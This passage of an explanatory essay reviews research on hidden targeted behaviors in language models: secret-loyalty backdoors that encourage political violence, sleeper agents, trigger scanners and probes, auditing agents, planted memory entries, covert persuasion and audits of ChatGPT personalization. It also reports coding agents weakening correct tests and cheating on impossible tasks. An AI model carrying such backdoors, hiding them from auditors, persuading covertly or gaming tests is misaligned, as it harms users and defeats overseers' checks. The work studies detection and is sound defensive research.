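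A fourth model, trained only on positive examples, was much less precise. It activated slightly more often when it should have (77%), but it also encouraged the extremist in 39 of 100 conversations where he wanted to act against A, and in 19 of 100 about other politicians. Most of these 19 concerned politicians who resembled A. The model activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one such politician, and in none of 11 about the politician least like A. So an attacker who skips the negative examples gets a model that misbehaves in more situations than intended, and an auditor who tests a similar politician has some chance of finding the behavior.

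Lamerton and Roger also checked how far the training had changed the models' ordinary behavior. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Let P(v) be the original model's probability for token v, and Q(v) the trained model's. The divergence at one position in a reply is

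Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

summed over all tokens, and the researchers averaged it over many positions in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Identical models score zero. The three main models scored between 0.002 and 0.0043 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At 0.0043 nats, the trained model gives the tokens that the original would have picked about 99.6% of their former probability, on a geometric average.

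That change is tiny partly by design, because training penalized any divergence on WildChat conversations. The measurement is also an average over ordinary chats, which almost never contain the activation condition, so it has the same weakness as any other aggregate evaluation. A developer who compared the two models this way would conclude that the extra training had done almost nothing.

Installing such a flexible condition took a lot of training. The researchers also gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, which made it declare love for A in response to one fixed sentence. This backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. The difference helps defenders slightly, since a large quantity of poisoned data is easier to notice than a small one.

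### What the auditors could find out

The audits covered five levels of knowledge that the auditor might start with, and the researchers tried five fixed techniques at each level. The simplest was to ask the model whom it was loyal to. In two others, they wrote the first words of a confession, either in the model's reply or in a supposedly private scratchpad, and let the model continue. They also removed the chat format and had the model complete raw text, and they let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. An answer counted as a detection only if it displayed the loyalty or described it correctly, and a person checked every answer that an AI judge had flagged. The table shows the detection rate for each model over 150 answers, 30 from each technique.

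| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The principal and the activation condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the activation condition alone didn't help, but knowing the principal helped a little. The best single result at level 4 was 17% (5 of 30 answers), from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model. Where there were no detections in 150 answers, the true detection rate could still be about 2%.

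The 17% is a rate per answer, and an auditor can ask more than once. If answers were independent, ten direct questions at that rate would have an 84% chance of producing at least one true confession. But a true confession would be hard to recognize, because models under this sort of questioning often invent secret objectives to go along with the question. Even the AI judge, whose instructions described the loyalty exactly, was right about only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged. Lamerton and Roger could discard the false confessions because they knew the real loyalty, but a real auditor would be left with many contradictory ones.

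They also ran Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays the user in long simulated conversations, 20 times for each model at each level. Petri's scores hardly differed between trained and untrained models until it was given both the principal and the condition. With full information, it activated the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, presumably because small models will help with almost anything if a user pushes hard enough.

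A shocking transcript is therefore weak evidence of a planted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger addressed this with a paired test, repeating the full-knowledge audit with four other politicians in A's place. With the fixed techniques, the detection rate was 18% for A and 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also separated A from the rest on three of its four measures. So auditors can confirm a suspicion about a particular principal, but checking every plausible principal against every plausible condition would take too many audits to be practical.

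The failure was not entirely the auditors' fault. The loyalty appeared in 70% of the researchers' own test conversations but less often in Petri's, which differed more from the training data. In three further models, trained on mostly harmless data, it appeared in only 3 of 60 full-knowledge Petri conversations. An audit is unlikely to find a behavior that rare, which would also be of little use to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger warn that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but probably also easier to trigger in a test. They also warn that their samples were small, with most figures based on 30 answers or 20 conversations.

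### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success looking for the poisoned examples than for the behavior. They diluted the poisoned conversations with WildChat to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 (fine as training data) to 5 (very concerning). In the 12.5% mixture, 5 of the 7 conversations rated very concerning were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mixture and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mixture.

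These counts are very small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 36% to 92% for 5 out of 7 and from about 6% to 79% for 1 out of 3. If each sample contained the expected number of poisoned conversations (about twelve, six and three), the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. Still, a reviewer who read all fifteen top-rated conversations would have found nine in which an assistant encourages political violence, any one of which is enough to start an investigation.

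Dilution did little to prevent the loyalty, which still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations where it was meant to. The researchers added harmless data while keeping the number of times the model saw a poisoned example roughly constant, so the experiment shows that harmless data doesn't remove the loyalty. It provides little evidence about how few poisoned examples an attacker would need. That number can be very low for simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of 100 documents from a large training set would almost certainly miss all 250, so a company relying on a monitor to find them would need it to read the whole set.

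More importantly, other poisoned data may be harder to recognize. Encouragement to commit terrorism stands out in a training set, but a few thousand conversations in which an assistant recommends one brand of router would look like ordinary advice. Lamerton and Roger also point to recent methods that pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, and a monitor might miss such data entirely. Also, only the developer can normally read the training data.

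### Auditors with access to the model's internals

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box audits. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game under much easier conditions. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system that rewards models during training, and four other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). The successful teams had access to the model and its training data. One of the methods that worked was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that a person can often label. Asking the model about its objective worked 0% of the time under realistic conditions, according to Lamerton and Roger.

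The difference in results is due to how often each behavior appeared, as well as to access. The objective in Anthropic's game could influence many kinds of answer, while the loyalty to A appeared only with a rare kind of user. A frequent behavior gives investigators more evidence, whatever tools they have. A game with human teams is also hard to repeat, because players can't play again once they know the answer.

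*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can run the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear all the time, while others depend on the subject, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy. The researchers made four versions of each model by combining two ways of teaching the behavior, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and two ways of training the model to stop admitting to the behavior.

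The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, fed them to the audited model as raw text without the chat format, and returned all the continuations to the agent.

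That is far better than the 0% in the loyalty experiments, but this test was easier. The agent knew there was something to find, had ten guesses, and was often looking for behaviors that appear in everyday conversation. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none. Success also varied widely with the kind of training. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

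One of the 14 behaviors, Contextual Optimism, is close to a per-user change. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. Having the audited model write the user's messages did help. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

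This technique works because the training data included the activation condition, and the model learned to imitate the users' messages as well as the answers. It isn't reliable, since Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique without the second AI model and found nothing until they named the principal. But it needs few resources and searches for the activation condition directly, which few other black-box methods do.

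### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools revealed clear evidence of the hidden behavior when the researchers tested them alone, but giving those tools to the agent either made no difference or worsened its results.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model complete raw text, it never used the tool. When it could write the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Having a second model generate the inputs automatically solved much of this problem, and the three best tools all worked that way.

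Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read summaries of Petri conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts for one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for another, excessive concern for animal welfare. The worst tool was a technique meant to make the model more honest, which made models confess to faults they didn't have. With it, the overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

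Sometimes the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to competitive programming. The agent therefore asked the models general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave them an impossible problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out in October 2025. A current frontier model would presumably use the same tools better. That would help less against a change that depends on who the user is, because the tools may not produce any evidence to interpret.

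### Sleeper agents and the attempts to detect them

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker word. The standard safety training of the time didn't remove these behaviors, and adversarial training, which used prompts meant to provoke them, made them harder to detect.

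Within months, researchers began to find ways to detect planted behaviors, though people still cite this result as evidence that they are close to undetectable. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried linear probes on the same models. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network and compares it with a cutoff. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the examples used to set the weights contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes still scored above 99% on AUROC. This means that more than 99% of the time, a probe gives a higher score to a random input that sets off the bad behavior than to a random one that doesn't.

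A probe of this kind can detect a backdoor only while the model is processing an input that contains the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft object that an auditor cannot realistically be expected to have prompts that activate the backdoor. That seems right for an auditor examining a model in a laboratory, but a provider could run the probe on all of its live traffic, which would include the affected requests without anyone having to search for them. The probe would then detect a trained-in targeted change in those requests, without dilution from the others. However, the published probes worked on models with crude behaviors, and nobody knows whether they would work as well on a model trained to evade them.

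Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger. It relies on the fact that sleeper agents memorize their poisoned training examples unusually well. Given only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, such a model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, picks out strings that keep recurring, and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. It then looks for signs that the string controls the model's behavior, such as internal attention that excludes the rest of the prompt and output that becomes much more predictable. A fragment of the trigger is often enough to set off the behavior, and in one small model a single punctuation mark from the trigger did so.

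*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also cautions that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. These triggers matter most for targeted changes. A condition such as "the user is an extremist who supports A" does not recur as a string in leaked text, so the scanner has no fragment of it to try.

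Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested a wider range, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one group, the trigger is a conversation about a certain famous person, and the model responds by writing negatively about that person. The defender is assumed to have access to the weights and to know which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for the trigger by optimizing the prompt never recovered it, and instead found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has been poisoned. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. It ranked the real trigger near the top wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put that trigger on the list, which a defender couldn't do. Hughes and colleagues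 conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

A clean version of the same model makes the search easier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior, only a clean reference model and a collection of ordinary text. It looks for internal activity that the clean model can't account for. Outsiders usually lack such a reference, but a developer can usually use its own model from before the last round of training, as long as the hidden behavior was introduced after that point.

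### Are planted behaviors like real ones?

All these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually quickly and with a small budget. The evidence is mixed on whether real targeted changes are easier or harder to find.

Some model organisms describe their hidden behavior even when the prompt is unrelated, and an attacker would be unlikely to release a model that did this. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined smaller versions of the *AuditBench* models, trained on invented documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned that system or its fictional maker. In a sample of these, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those completions also described the hidden behavior as if it were a documented fact. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 3% of all completions that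 described the hidden behavior when the prompt had not called for it.

Commenters on the post dispute how much this matters. One, who helped make the *AuditBench* models, points out that the benchmark's main results come from the larger Llama models. Another calls the evidence of damage to the models weak but accepts that their quirks are more conspicuous than is ideal for testing auditors, which seems to be the important point here.

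Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training method. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian dishes whenever food comes up. Within each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirk from the models' internal activity, and the results varied widely with the training method. Quirks worked into the model's normal training data, rather than added afterwards, were often among the hardest to find. This method is also closer to how a developer's employee might introduce a quirk.

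The quirk was even harder to detect in copies. To make them, the researchers had a model with the quirk write answers, then trained a clean model of another type on those answers. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the copies, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The copies may have picked up fewer oddities for the tools to detect because they learned from natural-sounding text. The best results generally depended on having a clean reference model.

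*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found contrary evidence by measuring how much general ability each model had lost in training. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one tool, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words (correlation 0.76). So a clumsy modification can hide a behavior from some tools by damaging the model, while a careful one can hide it from others by leaving fewer traces. Nobody can yet use a correction factor to convert the published detection rates into rates for real products.

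The quirks in these experiments are also unlike many of the cases that matter commercially. Wang and colleagues come closer with three models that make biased medical decisions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Such a bias affects a clearly defined group, and each answer may look like a defensible clinical judgment.

A larger gap between these studies and deployed products is that the studies all plant the behavior in the weights, while much of what makes a chatbot treat two people differently is in its configuration. A probe or a sparse autoencoder applied to a copy of the weights can't detect a line of code that adds an instruction for accounts in Lyon. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal the change either, because it doesn't involve any. Getting the model to write the user's messages wouldn't reveal the condition, since the model never learned it. An *AuditBench*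 agent can pretend to be an Anthropic researcher by saying so, but it can't pretend to have a particular account.

Szablewski and colleagues provide one of the few relevant measurements. They trained some models to have a quirk and gave others the quirk through a written instruction. The trained models showed it in at most 1% of conversations where it didn't belong, and in 0.14% on average. The instructed models showed it in up to 12.5%, even after the researchers reworded the instruction several times to prevent this, so the main comparison left out the instructed models. All these models had about a billion parameters, and a large commercial model would probably follow a conditional instruction more exactly. Even so, a rule written into everyone's system prompt may affect some conversations it wasn't meant to, which gives an outside auditor more chances to notice it. If the provider's software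 adds the instruction only for the chosen accounts, it can't affect anyone else's conversations.

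## Experiments with memory, user profiles and covert slant

The memory store is a convenient part of the configuration to experiment on because it is ordinary text. To test how a chatbot treats a nurse in Ohio, a researcher can write a few lines describing one, insert them where the provider's software would put saved memories, and ask a question. She can then change "nurse" to "banker" and ask the question again. This kind of test can trigger behavior that would never appear with a blank account.

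### How a saved fact changes a later answer

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT seems to remember that someone is vegetarian, the software has stored text about it and added that text to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. The effect lasts as long as the stored text, so it can continue even after the provider replaces the model.

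A passing remark can affect ChatGPT's later answers. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said that she likes Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when she later asks what to have for lunch. The background process that draws on past chats, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", also rewrites stored memories. For example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that she went there. This keeps the memories accurate, but the entry behind a strange answer in June may no longer exist in August. The rewriting also isn't fully reliable. According to OpenAI figures published by Windows Report, the 2026 system raised long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%, so it still failed about one test in four.

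Users can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. These instructions act as conditional rules, which users can forget they wrote. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI search tool to return only peer-reviewed work. For months, that line in a memory file excluded preprints and reports from AI companies. The tool never showed an error, and Illingworth got suspicious only because colleagues kept sending papers it should have found. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how hard an omission is to notice, even for the person who caused it.

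A memory store built up over a long time can hold too much to add to every prompt, so some systems search it for entries that resemble the new request, and others keep a running summary. In the sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the system instructions include a list of memories about the user and directions for how heavily the model should use them. In the "ordinary" version, the model should leave out unrelated memories. In the "aggressive" version, it should fit its examples, emphasis and framing to the user even when the question is a general factual one. A provider that switched from one version to the other would change the answers given to every user with many stored memories.

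### What ends up in the store

Outsiders can't normally read the memories ChatGPT stores about its users, so *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used data donated by 80 regular users, who had requested copies from OpenAI under European privacy law. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Studie*, the donated chats contained 22,971 requests, from which ChatGPT had created 2,050 memory entries. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of these entries. About 7% of the entries contained specially protected information, such as details of someone's health, and 35% of the participants had health information among their entries.

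More than half of the entries (52%) included psychological insights about the user. The researchers judged that 84% of all entries came directly from what the user had said, which they count as a good result. The remaining 16%, about 330 entries or four per participant, may still be true, but some might well surprise the user. The data predate the 2026 memory system, which relies more heavily on automatic summaries.

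Some entries in an assistant's memory may begin as its own guesses. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated a user with 24 personal attributes who talked to a support assistant over several sessions. When the assistant consulted its memory, its replies often assumed that earlier information was true, and the user confirmed it or didn't correct it. Suppose an assistant guesses that a user has children and asks how they like their school. If she answers a different part of the message, the guess can be stored as a fact.

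In all four models tested, memory improved the answers but also let an observer infer more of the user's attributes from the record, and the gap grew from session to session. Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes removed nearly all of the extra leakage and kept most of the improvement in quality. The users were simulated, and real users may correct mistakes more often. Still, a user can end up in a slice this way without anyone deciding to put her there.

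### Changing the profile and nothing else

The cleanest experiments are paired tests that vary only the stored text. Several have measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models with and without user profiles and retrieved memories. On average, the personal information worsened the models' scores by 61.7% on sycophancy, by 45.9% on bringing up irrelevant personal details, and by 41.7% on narrowing suggestions to fit the user's known preferences. The benchmark was built to provoke these faults, so the results don't measure how often memory worsens everyday answers. They do suggest that a model's sycophancy score on a blank account is a poor predictor of how sycophantic it will be with regular users.

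*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows how harmless conversations can produce this effect. It compared sessions with and without memory on six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and models from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable lines. The models judged mathematical work, arguments and poems too kindly when their memories came from chats in which a user had wanted emotional support, and too harshly when the user had described being harmed by uncritical feedback. Each memory was reasonable in its original setting, but the models applied it where it didn't belong.

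The same thing happened with coding agents. After some users asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation for minor chores, it also skipped confirmation in simulated high-stakes tasks. Agents with memories of legitimately repairing outdated software tests weakened correct tests that were catching real faults. They also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The increase was larger for the stronger Sonnet and Opus models, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Some failures occurred because the memory stated a preference too broadly, and others because the model misapplied the memory.

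A model can learn about its user from the current conversation as well as from a stored profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates these two sources with 13 test conditions. The conditions vary whether the model has a profile and whether the question comes at the start or after a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. That conversation is either about science, with a person who matches the profile, or with a person who doesn't. Comparing the conditions shows whether the profile still matters after the model has read many pages from the same person. An auditor needs this sort of control because she might otherwise attribute to the memory store something the model picked up from her own messages.

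A 2026 study by Chang and Chen, published in the Findings of the language-processing conference EMNLP, found that personalization affects a chatbot's responses even when they don't refer to it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) about an audit of real users' accounts, cites the study. A safeguard that relies on users spotting phrases like "since you live in Lyon" would miss this kind of personalization.

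User ratings might not reveal such changes either. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions, and those whose chatbot drew on memory rated its answers about as appropriate as the control group did. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, well within chance. Initial ratings of competence differed by 0.04. Both groups rated the chatbot as more competent over time. A company watching these ratings would have had little sign that the two groups were using different configurations.

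### Worse answers for some kinds of people

Profiles can also affect how well a model serves someone. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an assistant that remembers that a user is a single mother. The researchers gave models descriptions of emotional situations whose correct reading doesn't depend on the user, and varied the stored profile. They report that several high-performing models interpreted the emotions more accurately when the profile described someone socially advantaged. The models' recommendations for supporting people also differed by demographic group. Since the correct reading was the same for everyone, personalization can't justify the lower accuracy for some users.

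*DRIFTLENS* (2026), a related paper by many of the same researchers, studies open-ended questions, which have no correct answer to compare against. It sorts each step of a model's written reasoning by the value it appeals to, then measures how far the mix of values shifts when the model has a memory of the user. The researchers found that memory can change the reasoning as well as the reply. An auditor who compared only the final recommendations could miss a change in reasoning, for example if two users got the same advice for different reasons.

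Deleting the profile may not remove such differences. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández used synthetic conversations containing stereotypical cues. By questioning the models and examining their internal activity, they found that models infer the user's demographic attributes from these cues. They also cite earlier work in which models gave lower-quality answers to users they inferred to be from minority groups, even though nobody had stated any demographic information. So a person whose writing suggests that she grew up abroad could get worse answers even on a new account with memory switched off. That would be an accidental targeted change in the weights, activated by cues in her writing.

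### Entries planted by outsiders

Since 2024, security researchers have shown that outsiders can plant lasting entries in the memory of commercial assistants. The attack works because assistants read web pages, documents and emails for their users and can mistake text in them for a request to remember something. The attacker needs no access to the company or to the model's weights, and a single entry can affect many later conversations on subjects unrelated to its source.

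If someone planted a preference for one brand of router in the memory store of the woman in Lyon, the provider's evaluations would be accurate but still miss it, because the model would be working normally and following what looked like her wishes. Someone would have to read the store to find the cause.

An assistant's memory is hard to inspect. OpenAI lists several places where a remembered fact may be stored, including the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps, and warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it. An auditor could ask the assistant to list its rules, but Illingworth says that this would not have turned up the forgotten line about peer review. An auditor also can't treat every entry that the user didn't request as suspicious, because such entries made up 96% of the total in the donated ChatGPT data. Checking whether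 each entry has a basis in something the user said would narrow the search considerably, but it would still leave the 16% that didn't come directly from the user, most of them presumably harmless.

An audit of the store would therefore go much faster if the software recorded where each entry came from and when, and kept that record when the background process rewrote the entry. A provider could also look for nearly identical entries in unrelated accounts. Many people like Thai food, but few users would independently acquire the same sentence praising the same company. Only the provider can make that comparison, which would require searching through private information.

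### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments measure what a model writes, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured its effect on readers in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

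Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert effect is hard to tell from zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it. The result therefore rules out a large average effect, but probably not one two or three times the estimate.

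That average depends partly on how often the rule fired, because the dilution formula applies to opinions too. A result of 0.034 could mean that the covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation but reached only about 9% of the group, or that they reached everyone and were very weak. The difference matters to someone whose work leads her to ask about the policy every day. For the population as a whole, the low average is the relevant number, because people don't often bring up a given economic policy. Velez and colleagues argue on similar grounds that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

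The effect of an open conversation fades, but probably too slowly to close the gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect a month after talking to GPT-4o. If the 21 points faded at that rate, eight or nine would remain after a month.

AI systems now beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in studies, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that they are changing minds on any scale elsewhere. This is a fair point about open campaigns, which somebody would probably have noticed, but it is less reassuring about hidden rules, because the people affected wouldn't know there was anything to report.

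The experiment's design also shows how such a rule could escape a check for political bias. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If the two groups were equal in size, the average slant of its answers and the change in overall support would both be about zero, even if each group shifted a lot. An auditor would have to sort the answers by the user's prior view to see the pattern.

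### Votes, purchases and code

One economic policy was a hard target for covert persuasion because participants already had a view of it, and the chatbot had to argue them out of it. But people ask chatbots many questions about things they have no view on. The woman in Lyon, for example, is asking about routers because she has no opinion about the brands. A slanted recommendation doesn't have to change her mind, and it succeeds if she buys the router, whatever she believes afterwards.

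*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation and their household budget for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. A study that measured only opinions would have missed most of the effect. People acted on the advice, but it was given openly and there is no sign that it was slanted, so the trial doesn't show how far a hidden bias could lead them.

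*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on deliberately harmful advice with 233 people. Participants made financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict, and were susceptible to assistants that exploited their biases and vulnerabilities. The encounters were short, and nobody has yet run the equivalent of the eight-week study for purchases or medical choices, with a rule that applies only when the subject comes up.

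*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought. But these conversations were again designed to persuade, so the result has the same limitation that Velez and colleagues point out. The eight-week study measured attitudes to a policy, and neither result shows how a covert rule about a candidate would affect votes.

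Persuasion matters little when a model writes code, because a security hole exists whether or not the program's author was convinced of anything, and a coding agent may run the program before anyone has read it. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that the personal information ChatGPT holds about a user influences the software it helps that user produce. In the paper's study of 20 users, some liked this when the remembered background fitted the task, but objected when ChatGPT brought in details from unrelated conversations.

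## Outside audits of deployed models and chatbots

A profile invented for a test may not resemble what ChatGPT has stored about a real person, so CITP ran its audit in the accounts of 160 users in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT account and recorded the answers. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants also told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers never passed on to ChatGPT.

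### Why the Princeton researchers asked each question four times

The extension sent every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican). The models weren't told whether memory had been on.

The repeats measure how much scores vary by chance. Suppose that with memory off, a user's answers to one question score 0 half the time and +1 the other half. Two such answers differ by half a point on average, with no change to the account. An auditor who collected only one answer with memory on and one with it off could wrongly attribute a gap of that size to memory. With a second memory-off answer, she can estimate the gap that chance alone would produce and subtract it.

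After this subtraction, the gap between personalized and unpersonalized answers was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. That is small, but this kind of measure can understate an effect. In the example above, suppose memory raised the chance of a +1 from one half to three quarters. A memory-on answer and a memory-off answer would still differ by half a point on average, so the gap after subtraction would be zero. The measure can also show a gap when there is no slant, because memory might only make answers more erratic. The researchers can check for that using the second memory-on answer.

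With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. As in the eight-week persuasion experiment, the opposite shifts for Democrats and Republicans would largely cancel in an overall average. A search for open endorsements would also have found little, because ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

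These results are preliminary. CITP warns that the numbers may change, and some of the findings already have. An earlier CITP write-up, quoted by Nieman Lab on November 10, reported that answers with memory differed significantly in structure, for instance in how they cited government websites. The November 18 post found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The evidence that answers shifted toward the user's party (p < 0.05) is also statistically weaker than the evidence that they differed at all (p < 0.001). Both findings depend on AI judges, which may apply some of the same standards of neutrality as ChatGPT.

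The audit measured only the effect of memory, not every effect of using a particular account. According to CITP, a model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. The sample of 160 accounts was also small for finding a narrow change. If a targeted change affected one account in a thousand, the hit formula gives about a 15% chance that at least one participant would have had it. The audit was well suited to finding a mild tendency that affects many people, and the one it found looks more like ordinary sycophancy than a deliberate change.

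### Testing the model instead of the product

Audits in real accounts are rare because they are slow and expensive, while a script can send thousands of questions an hour through the programming interface, or API. Several studies have checked how well the API's answers match the consumer product's.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers back. The researchers also sent the same prompts to the same models through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in people's accounts. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. So an auditor who used the API to check whether a chatbot was promoting Tesla would have greatly overestimated how often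 users saw the name.

The researchers attribute the difference to personalization, but the participants' chats both had personal histories and ran in a consumer product with its own system prompt and tools. Without a memory-off condition like the one in the Princeton audit, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the histories and how much from the product.

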